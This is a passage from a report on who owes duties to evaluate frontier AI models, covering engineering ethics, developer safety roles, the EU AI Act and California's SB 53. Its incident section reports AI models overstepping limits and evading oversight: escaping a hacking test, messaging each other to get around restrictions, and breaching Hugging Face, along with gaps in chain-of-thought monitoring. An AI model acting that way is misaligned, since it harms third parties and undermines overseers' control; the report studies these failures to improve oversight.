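Engineers and computer scientists have written some of these duties down. The code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold public safety paramount. If someone endangers life or property by overruling their judgement, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires computing professionals to report signs of risks that might result in harm. They also have a special responsibility to provide "objective, credible evaluations", according to *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*, and should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning.

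The argument for professional duties is that the public places a special trust in professionals, and those who accept the trust accept its terms. But a professional code binds only those who have accepted it, which a virologist or hobbyist who tests models may never have done. A professional body also cannot make something morally required just by writing it down. For people outside the profession, its rulings are better treated as evidence of what experienced practitioners think a decent person would do.

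One ruling by the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review involves an engineer whose position closely resembles that of a former insider. Engineer A designed and built a barn, then sold it four years later. The new owner extended it by cutting away parts of the columns and footings that held up the roof, and the town approved the work. Engineer A heard about this, feared the barn might collapse under heavy snow, and told the town supervisor, who promised to look into it but did nothing. The Board thought Engineer A should write to the owner and the supervisor, keep watching, and eventually set a deadline before going to county or state officials. Its formal conclusion was milder, finding that Engineer A had already met the ethical obligation by telling the supervisor, but should also write to the owner.

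In an earlier case, the Board asked more of a local government engineer who knew that a bridge had rotten supports. Officials had let a retired bridge inspector, who was not an engineer, examine the bridge, and then reopened it with a weight limit that log trucks and tankers ignored. The Board called for a "full-bore" campaign because the danger was more imminent and widespread and because the bridge was part of the engineer's job. It did not ask Engineer A to inspect the barn again or calculate the new load on its roof. An outsider with good reason to worry had to warn people, but investigating was up to others. The Board also wanted the bridge engineer to consider whether the retired inspector had practised engineering without a licence, which suggests that retired experts who can usefully raise a concern may still be the wrong people to certify safety.

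Engineer A had also designed the original barn. People who helped create a risk plausibly have more reason to deal with it than strangers do. The preamble to ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* similarly connects software engineers' opportunities to do good or harm with their roles in developing systems. But contribution alone is a weak basis for a duty to evaluate. Thousands of biologists wrote papers that developers later used to train models, and hardly any of them could have foreseen that use. Collins discusses the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand plane into Mount Erebus, which killed 257 people. The inquiry blamed the airline's procedures more than the individuals who had made the mistake. Collins argues that people who act reasonably do not control the wider circumstances in which their actions combine to cause harm.

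A past contribution matters more if people still rely on it. Someone who wrote a set of test questions and knows that a developer still uses them to decide on releases has good reason to tell the developer about a flaw. Contributors also tend to know things that few others do, as Engineer A knew which columns mattered. That knowledge may explain more of the duty than the causal link does, since a stranger who had studied the plans as closely would have nearly as much reason to speak.

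### Taking up the slack

Suppose the developer doesn't run a test that it should run. Philosophers say that people "take up the slack" when they carry burdens that others should have carried. David Miller's *Taking up the slack* examines cases in which a group could avert a harm by sharing the work fairly, but some members shirk. Miller holds that the shirkers alone are responsible for the injustice that remains. If Bert steals Anne's money and runs away, it would be bizarre to tell Charles to pay her back.

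Collins answers that the unfairness to Charles does not settle what Charles might owe Anne. The shirker is also just as much to blame when someone else is asked to help. In an example from Finley (2023), *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, two people stand by a pond where two children are drowning, and each could easily save one. One person does nothing, so the other saves both, but only barely. Finley argues that the idle person has failed in a duty to rescue the children and has also wronged the rescuer by forcing them to do more than their share.

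Finley thinks that a rescuer's duty depends on their abilities, the size of the need, the burden they can reasonably be asked to bear, and how much others can be expected to do. "Expected" can mean either that others ought to act or that they probably will. For example, people can believe that a developer ought to test its model but predict that it won't. In Finley's view, this prediction increases what outsiders have to do, but the developer is still obliged to do all the testing.

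Collins would hesitate to call this slack-taking. A share of a duty makes sense inside an organisation, whose roles determine who does what. A developer, a few volunteers and a retired virologist belong to no common organisation, so an outsider who runs a skipped test is not doing part of the developer's share. The outsider either has an individual duty to run it or has none. Wealth or advantage would also be a poor guide to who should repair a harm. Collins thinks that Qantas would not owe compensation to the families of the Erebus crash victims even if it had more money than Air New Zealand and had gained passengers because of the crash.

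Collins proposes that people acquire such duties by exchanging commitments to a permissible goal. If reasonable efforts towards the goal then cause harm, and nobody's individual wrongdoing explains who should repair it, each of them has a duty to help. Suppose Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts. Despite taking reasonable care, Bert drops a piano on Anne's foot, and he can't pay her hospital bill. Charles then has a duty to help pay it that a stranger doesn't have. Not everyone who works for a company has made such a commitment. Collins doubts that an airline's cabin cleaners must share the cost of a crash, though a safety engineer may have committed to keeping passengers safe.

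This fits an evaluator who has worked closely with a developer to make a model safe, when an honest and careful test missed something. It does not apply if the developer skipped the test to meet a launch date, because Charles owes nothing if Bert was reckless. Collins is also concerned with repairing harm, whereas testing is meant to prevent it. Finley's rescue principle therefore supports an outsider's duty to evaluate a negligent developer's model better than Collins's commitments do. It also brings back Singer's questions about how much the outsider must sacrifice and how likely the effort is to succeed.

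Philosophers who agree that people should do more when others shirk still disagree about whether anyone may force them to. In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska describes this dispute in the debate over refugees, where one side recognises an enforceable duty to do what others have left undone and the other recognises only a humanitarian obligation. A virologist could likewise have a moral duty to help with a test even if no government should force them to.

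### Cost and access

Other people's failures can make morality more demanding for those who behave well. Collins argues that this cannot be a general objection, because it would also rule out helping victims of oppression. Keeping a promise can also be too demanding, yet nobody concludes that promises never bind. Heavy burdens count against particular duties, so they can excuse someone from months of unpaid testing without giving them a good reason to avoid sending a short email.

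Lack of access is a better objection. If people have a duty only to do what they can do, someone who can use only the public version of a model has no duty to find out what it would reveal without its safeguards. Finley's pond cases support this. If three children are drowning and an exhausted rescuer can save only two, the rescuer does not wrong the third child, though the shirker who could have saved that child does.

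People without access can still write a warning, and some can get access by asking. The objection is also weaker for someone who promised a result without checking whether they could deliver it. A contractor who accepts a two-week job and finds on the first day that it needs six weeks may not be able to finish, but should tell the client at once instead of handing in a confident report. A developer that refuses access for no good reason may prevent outsiders from acquiring a duty to test, but it then has even more reason to run the test itself.

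### Four people with the same suspicion

The hypothetical developer plans to release its model in two weeks. Its biology test contains only written questions. Four people notice that users will also be able to upload photographs of failed experiments and ask what went wrong, and each suspects that the test has missed a danger.

The evaluation lead designed the test and works for the developer. The membership duty discussed earlier would be enough to require action, and nearly every other route to a duty adds to it. The lead accepted the job, colleagues rely on the result, and the developer can supply the model, the staff and the time. The lead should arrange a test with photographs or, if two weeks is too short, ask for a delay.

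Suppose a developer pays a red-teamer to attack a model's safeguards with written prompts, and the red-teamer suspects that photographs could get past them. Testing photographs without permission would exceed the red-teamer's authority under the contract, and the red-teamer might have to bear the consequences. But a report that describes the safeguards as strong without mentioning photographs would mislead the people who rely on it. The red-teamer should report the suspicion and offer to test it. If the developer agrees and pays, the red-teamer will have a duty to run that test too.

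The volunteer is competing in a contest that awards a prize for getting past the safeguards on a preview version. Its rules don't require anyone to look for gaps in the biology test. However, the volunteer has told two other contestants about a plan to try the photographs, and both have moved on to other attacks. The volunteer should now either try the photographs within the rules or tell the other two about the change of plan. A volunteer who still suspects a gap should report it even if the report wins nothing, because a serious danger matters far more than a small chance at a prize.

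The retired virologist wrote some of the test's questions three years ago and has no access to the new model. Some invented numbers illustrate how the virologist could have a duty to warn without a duty to test. Suppose the suspicion has a 20 per cent chance of being right. An email takes two hours and has a 25 per cent chance of persuading the developer to act, so it has a 5 per cent chance of closing a real gap. Building a test for the public version would take 200 hours, and the safeguards would block most of it, so the chance of persuading the developer would rise only to 30 per cent and the chance of closing a real gap to 6 per cent. If the developer granted proper access, a test that took the same time might have a 90 per cent chance of persuading it, which would raise the chance of closing a real gap to 18 per cent.

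Given these figures, the virologist clearly ought to send the email, and should include an offer to help if the developer provides access. The other 198 hours of work would add only one percentage point, so Singer's principle would require them only if the harm were likely and terrible enough and the virologist had nothing better to do with the time. With access, the case for testing would be much stronger, but the virologist could still reasonably decline if the work meant neglecting a sick partner.

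In the table, the lead and the red-teamer are ACM members, and the other two have not accepted any professional code that covers the case.

| | Evaluation lead | Paid red-teamer | Volunteer | Retired virologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for the developer | Yes, within the role | Yes, within the contract | No, has permission only | No |
| Promise or contract | To run the evaluation properly | To run the agreed attacks and report honestly | To follow the contest rules | None |
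| Reliance by others | Colleagues rely on the whole evaluation | The developer relies on the report | Two contestants rely on the offer | Possibly, if the old questions are still in use |
| Ability to help | High | High if the developer agrees | Low for testing, high for warning | Low for testing, high for warning |
| Professional code | Report the risk | Report the risk | None accepted | None accepted, but the barn case is a guide |
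| Past contribution | Designed the test | None | None | Wrote some of the questions |
| Slack if others fail | Cover for colleagues and press for a delay | Warn someone more senior | Warn again, test only if cheap | Warn again, then go to an authority |
| Owes a test of the photographs | Yes, personally or through others | Only under a new agreement | A limited try, or notice to the contestants | No, unless access makes it feasible at a reasonable cost |
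| Owes a warning | Yes, to those who decide on release | Yes, in the report | Yes, through the contest's reporting channel | Yes, in writing |

Suppose the lead receives all three warnings but does nothing about them because the launch date matters more. The lead has failed in a duty to the public and, if Finley is right, has also treated the other three unfairly by leaving them with more to do. Those three still don't become responsible for the whole evaluation. The red-teamer should write to the lead's manager, as far as the contract's confidentiality terms allow. The virologist can follow the advice in the barn case and write again with a deadline, then contact a public body that can investigate the test.

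## Assigned safety roles inside AI developers

When the lead of the invented evaluation ignored three warnings, the red-teamer could only write to the lead's manager. Real developers usually assign safety roles to more people. Anthropic and OpenAI both set out in published frameworks who assesses a model's dangers, who reviews the assessment and who approves a release. Anthropic gives one named officer a share in the final decision, while OpenAI has a committee that advises the executives who make it.

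### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses catastrophic risks. The main document it requires is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write the report. Other employees then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

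The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for safety work, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it.

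On paper, the RSO can block a release by withholding approval. But the RSO is an employee who has to agree with the chief executive, and the approval procedure doesn't cover disagreements between them.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with the power to choose board members, normally see the Risk Report, the internal comments and the decision only after it has been made. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report. This seems sensible, because a company in a race will find that argument especially tempting. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

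Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously to the RSO or to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. A board member also receives any complaint about the RSO. In March, Anthropic (2026) also announced that staff could make informal inquiries about possible violations, which should help people who are unsure whether they have seen one. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the Risk Report without redactions. Most of them now get a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report.

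### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of safety leaders from across the company. It assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group can recommend a release, ask for stronger protections or advise a delay, but leadership makes the final decision, according to AINews. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices.

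It is less clear who runs the evaluations that the SAG reviews. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it could go to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes new "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It says that the SAG "may" review the company's determinations, so it is unclear how many the group sees.

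| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Internal experts, with outside testers where appropriate | Internal research and safety teams |
| Who reviews the assessment | Other staff and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO together | Company leadership, on the SAG's advice |
| Role of the board | Sees the report and decision afterwards, and must approve if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks | A board committee oversees safety practices |

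Both companies also write the rules that these people apply. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI announced in August that it was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, for its hacking ability.

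### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk under the three lines model. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk and who manage it from day to day, such as a bank's traders. The second line, such as the risk department, sets limits and challenges the traders' judgement. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the traders and the risk department are doing their jobs. Auditors report to the board so that managers can't easily hide a bad finding.

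Researchers who train models at a frontier developer are like traders at a bank, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works somewhat like the bank's risk department. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does some of both jobs, overseeing how colleagues follow the company's safety policy but also approving releases. If a release went badly, an inquiry into whether Anthropic had followed its policy would partly have to examine the RSO's own conduct. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which helps, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. A bad decision could therefore pass if it was carefully documented.

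Evaluation teams are also hard to classify. Judging models that other people have trained is a kind of oversight, but the teams need oversight too, because testing a model's hacking skills with some of its safeguards off is itself dangerous.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider what internal auditors at a developer could check. One option is to audit the model itself, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour. This gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it is expensive, needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. The findings also go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards.

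Auditors could instead check the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills for this. Or they could check governance, including who has the authority to stop a release and whether concerns reach that person. A governance audit is the cheapest and its findings stay valid longest, but it doesn't directly constrain any technical system. Gomez and colleagues think that systems and governance deserve more attention than they get, because safety increasingly depends on the organisation as well as the model. An audit at all three levels would be the most robust and cost the most.

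A company's own auditors can see secret material with less risk of a leak than an outside firm, but outsiders are more likely to doubt their independence. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief audit executive run the work and bring in outside specialists. The specialists could, for example, read policies and interview staff, while only employees examined the most sensitive code.

Audits are also hard to time. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer that audits once a year will release about three of them between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals. It would make sense to check monitoring often, since engineers change it often, and the board's role once a year.

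The proposal also covers concerns that Jonas Schuett raised in earlier work, including whether auditors can stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still run. Reporting to the board gives an auditor little independence if the board rarely contradicts the founder. The proposal is a set of design options with no track record yet at frontier developers. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

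### Who noticed the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, on its own systems. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, also took part.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It is nearly the only evidence of what the company's staff knew. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined how the models behaved, but OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope.

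| Date | Who noticed | What they saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw a model leaving messages for other models and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security responders, after an automatic alert | Traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after a service failed | Found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service, took it offline and made repairs. Tests resumed on 7 July |
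| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had suffered a security incident, the worst of which took place from 11 to 13 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Security responders, after another alert | Stopped the ExploitGym tests and worked out that OpenAI's models were probably responsible |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July, after Hugging Face, the victim, had announced it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

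The most troubling part of this timeline is that leaders at OpenAI were unaware of information the company already had. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI writes that on 5 July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders therefore treated the incident as a break-in at one service, when the company had grounds to suspect that its models were working together to get around their restrictions.

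OpenAI already used automatic monitors in much of its training and internal coding to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the monitors did not run on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

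To run the test, OpenAI had to turn off the filters that block hacking. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, since a monitor can read a model's reasoning without stopping it from solving anything. OpenAI says its monitoring had concentrated more on internal coding than on research. As a result, the most dangerous tests had less supervision than some of the company's everyday programming.

The people who chose the tasks and time limits were also making safety decisions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. The company found that models given a lot of time for such tasks took increasingly risky approaches. Evaluators therefore have to decide when a model should give up.

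It is hard to tell which individuals failed. The team that saw the problem in late May might have told nobody, or told someone who did nothing, and OpenAI doesn't say which. The on-call staff in June may have judged reasonably given the information they had. On Collins's account, they could still have failed in a duty but had a good excuse, like the Starbucks executive who wrongly relied on a colleague. Whoever designed OpenAI's procedures has a weaker excuse, because a company that tests models for hacking skills should expect some of them to hack something.

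OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary from the same day it wrote that they "should have". The timeline supports the stronger wording, which means that OpenAI ought to have acted sooner, not only that it was able to.

Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

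### What OpenAI changed

Much of OpenAI's response was technical, including stricter isolation for tests, but the company is also writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as a model trying to get around a restriction or coordinating with other models without permission. The rules are also meant to settle which teams must respond and who may pause a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI says it needs them because such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer may see a misused password while a safety researcher sees a model cheating, and neither may realise that they are looking at the same incident.

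The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and the people who receive them may end the experiment. Probably the most useful change is that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not have been a sufficient reason under the new rule. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

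The monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. There is some evidence that it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This evidence is limited because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

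A new incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the live internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running. The monitors and the rules for responders had both changed since July, so one can't tell how much each change helped. Still, monitors alone would not have been enough, since in June responders investigated an alert and the test continued anyway.

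### Whether named roles are enough

The best argument for giving safety duties to particular employees is that they know the company's systems better than outsiders do. With enough resources, they may even outdo large groups of outside testers. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find as many ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached this goal in October 2026, after a comparison with recent bounties on biological weapons, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

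Employees can also have authority that volunteers and other outsiders lack, such as the power to stop tests. Once OpenAI's responders understood what was happening in July, they shut down the tests within about a day, and the company later stopped all work with the prototype. A named role also gives worried colleagues someone to ask. A junior engineer who isn't sure whether a test breaks company policy can ask the RSO, whereas an instruction to "raise it with leadership" may leave them unsure whom to ask.

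People in these roles may still give way to the commercial pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe. Anthropic acknowledges that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The structure of the roles also raises some concern, because the SAG can only advise and the RSO has to say no to the chief executive.

A safety officer's influence depends on the company's rules as much as on the job title. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy promises a delay in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or when all of its competitors have stronger protections. The company may still pause at other times, but it has not promised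 to. An RSO who wanted to stop a release could cite a commitment under the old policy, but would now more often have to persuade the company.

OpenAI's conduct after July is contrary evidence. It paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, and in November it said it had held back a version of Astra to meet its safety standards. These delays were costly, but they came after a public scandal, when rushing ahead would also have been bad for business, so they are weak evidence of what the SAG could achieve in an ordinary month.

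The July incident is much better evidence for the worry that people with separate roles leave gaps between them than for the worry about commercial pressure. Several people at OpenAI had relevant roles, and most of them seem to have done something, but none of them put the warnings together in time. Something similar happened at the invented developer whose evaluation and deployment teams each did their job while an untested model was released. The incident is weak evidence about commercial pressure because the prototype had no launch date, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone kept the test running to please customers.

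Longer job descriptions will help close such gaps for problems that somebody has already seen, but the next incident may not resemble the last. A rule that staff must pause a test when they can't explain an alert is more promising, because it doesn't require them to know whose problem it is. Internal auditors could also look for dangerous tests that no monitor covers. Auditors who reviewed monitoring in June 2026 might well have found that ExploitGym was one of them.

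Developers still need to decide clearly who can restart a test. OpenAI's tests resumed two days after responders found the break-in on 5 July, and its account doesn't name anyone who approved the restart. The models began breaking into Hugging Face four days later.

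## What current law requires of the developer and its evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI can loosen the safety rules they write for themselves, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but they can't change the law. The main laws on testing frontier models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three place the duty on the developer, but they differ on whether outsiders must take part.

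Suppose the hypothetical developer's evaluation lead ignored the warnings about photographs and the company released the model without outside testing. Its previous model read only text. A month after the release, an academic shows that the new model can use a photograph of a failed experiment to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The company's written test missed this, but nobody has been hurt so far. The company has an annual turnover of €10 billion and used enough computing power to fall under all three laws.

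### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers (the Act's word for developers) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, these providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. A recital, which explains the law but imposes no duties, mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing.

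The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while one that doesn't sign has to show this another way. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories.

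*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers evaluation. Meta is not on the list.

### Responsibility inside a signatory

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full chapter. In Commitment 8, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, and the Code describes one arrangement that counts as doing so. Under it, the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors them. A board committee oversees the whole process, and someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether it works. This arrangement closely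 resembles the three lines model. Management must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Collins argued that a company with a duty should set up roles so that the duty is reliably carried out, and Commitment 8 requires much the same thing. But the company makes the commitment, so if the monitoring executive never looks at a test result, the company has failed to meet it. The Code contains no penalty for the executive.

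The Code also lists outside auditors, where a company has them, among the "levels of their organisation" to which the company can allocate responsibilities. A signatory could therefore make an audit firm responsible for checking its risk management, but it would still have to make sure that somebody did it.

### Who has to run the tests

Signatories need not employ the people who evaluate their models. Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant danger. The suggested qualifications are a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method that the person designed, or three years of work in the field. The retired virologist who spotted the gap in the photograph test could well qualify for such a team.

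These teams also need suitable access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Dave Kasten says outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice, roughly half that.

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must test the model themselves and also bring in independent external evaluators. These evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models, and receive the same kinds of access, time and support as an internal team.

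"Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control when reaching conclusions. This doesn't obviously rule out payment, since a firm that earns 2 per cent of its income from a developer hardly depends on it, though one that earns 60 per cent does. The Code sets no threshold, and signatories have an interest in choosing a lenient one.

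To get the work, evaluators need good information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. An evaluator who leaks a secret may breach a contract with the developer, but the Code provides no penalty that the Commission could impose on the evaluator.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. A signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. For example, evaluators must not deliberately endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who breaks the rules loses this protection but doesn't owe a fine under the Code.

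### Two ways to go without outside evaluators

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Finally, the signatory must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

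This seems reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but the reference model doesn't need to have been tested by outsiders. It can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, if the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The Code also lets signatories disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and a model exempted this way can later serve as the reference for another. A developer could release four successive models, each slightly better than the last, and compare each only with the one before. The fourth might be noticeably more capable than the first without any outsider having tested it. The developer would have to believe at every step that the risk had not materially grown, but it could honestly believe this and still miss a gradual change. The exemption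 should matter less for flagship models, which developers release largely because they are better than the previous ones.

The second exemption applies when a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then go ahead without a qualified evaluator, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

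A developer could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that nobody was available. The Code provides some protection against this, because signatories must give external evaluators adequate time and access, and a search that offered neither would be hard to defend. A signatory that uses either exemption must also justify it in the Model Report, which describes the model's risks and goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

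### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, get access to models, order providers to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

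The European Commission prefers persuading companies to punishing them, and its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with companies as "a first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. One set of questions concerned safety and covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

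In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned a possible recall. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised recalls publicly over specific incidents. But the Office has limited capacity to check companies' evaluations itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

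The European Commission can appoint outside experts to test models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires these experts to declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, protect secrets and maintain proper security. To assess their independence, the Commission looks at any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It can require a developer to give them as much access as the developer's own employees have. An expert who stops being independent or fails to protect secrets can lose the appointment.

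### The photograph case in Europe

If the hypothetical developer signed the Code, it has departed from it in two ways. First, it used no outside evaluators. Neither exemption applies, because photographs create a new way for the model to cause harm and the company never looked for an evaluator. Second, its own test was inadequate, because the Code requires evaluations in every modality (such as text or images) that is relevant to the risk.

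The Commission can fine the company only if it finds a breach of the Act. Departing from a voluntary code isn't enough by itself, but it would be strong evidence of a breach because the company chose the code as its way of complying. With a turnover of €10 billion, the company could be fined up to €300 million.

A company that never signed would be in a slightly better position on the first point, because Article 55 doesn't expressly require outside evaluators. It would still have to explain why a written test was good enough for a model that reads images.

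Suppose instead that the company tested with photographs, hired good outsiders and still missed the danger because the academic's technique was entirely new. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art methods, but nobody can promise that these will catch everything, so the company probably met its obligations before release. After the academic's finding, it must reassess the risk, strengthen the safeguards if the risk is no longer acceptable, and update its Model Report. Ignoring the finding would be the company's first failure to meet its obligations.

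### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including internal governance, the review of risk assessments before release decisions, and the use of third parties to assess risks and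 safeguards.

A developer must write about its use of third parties, but the law doesn't set a minimum for that use. A statement such as "We ask outside experts to test our models where appropriate" might be enough. When it releases a new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it could truthfully report that none were.

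An earlier draft would have required large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Illinois requires annual audits starting in 2027.

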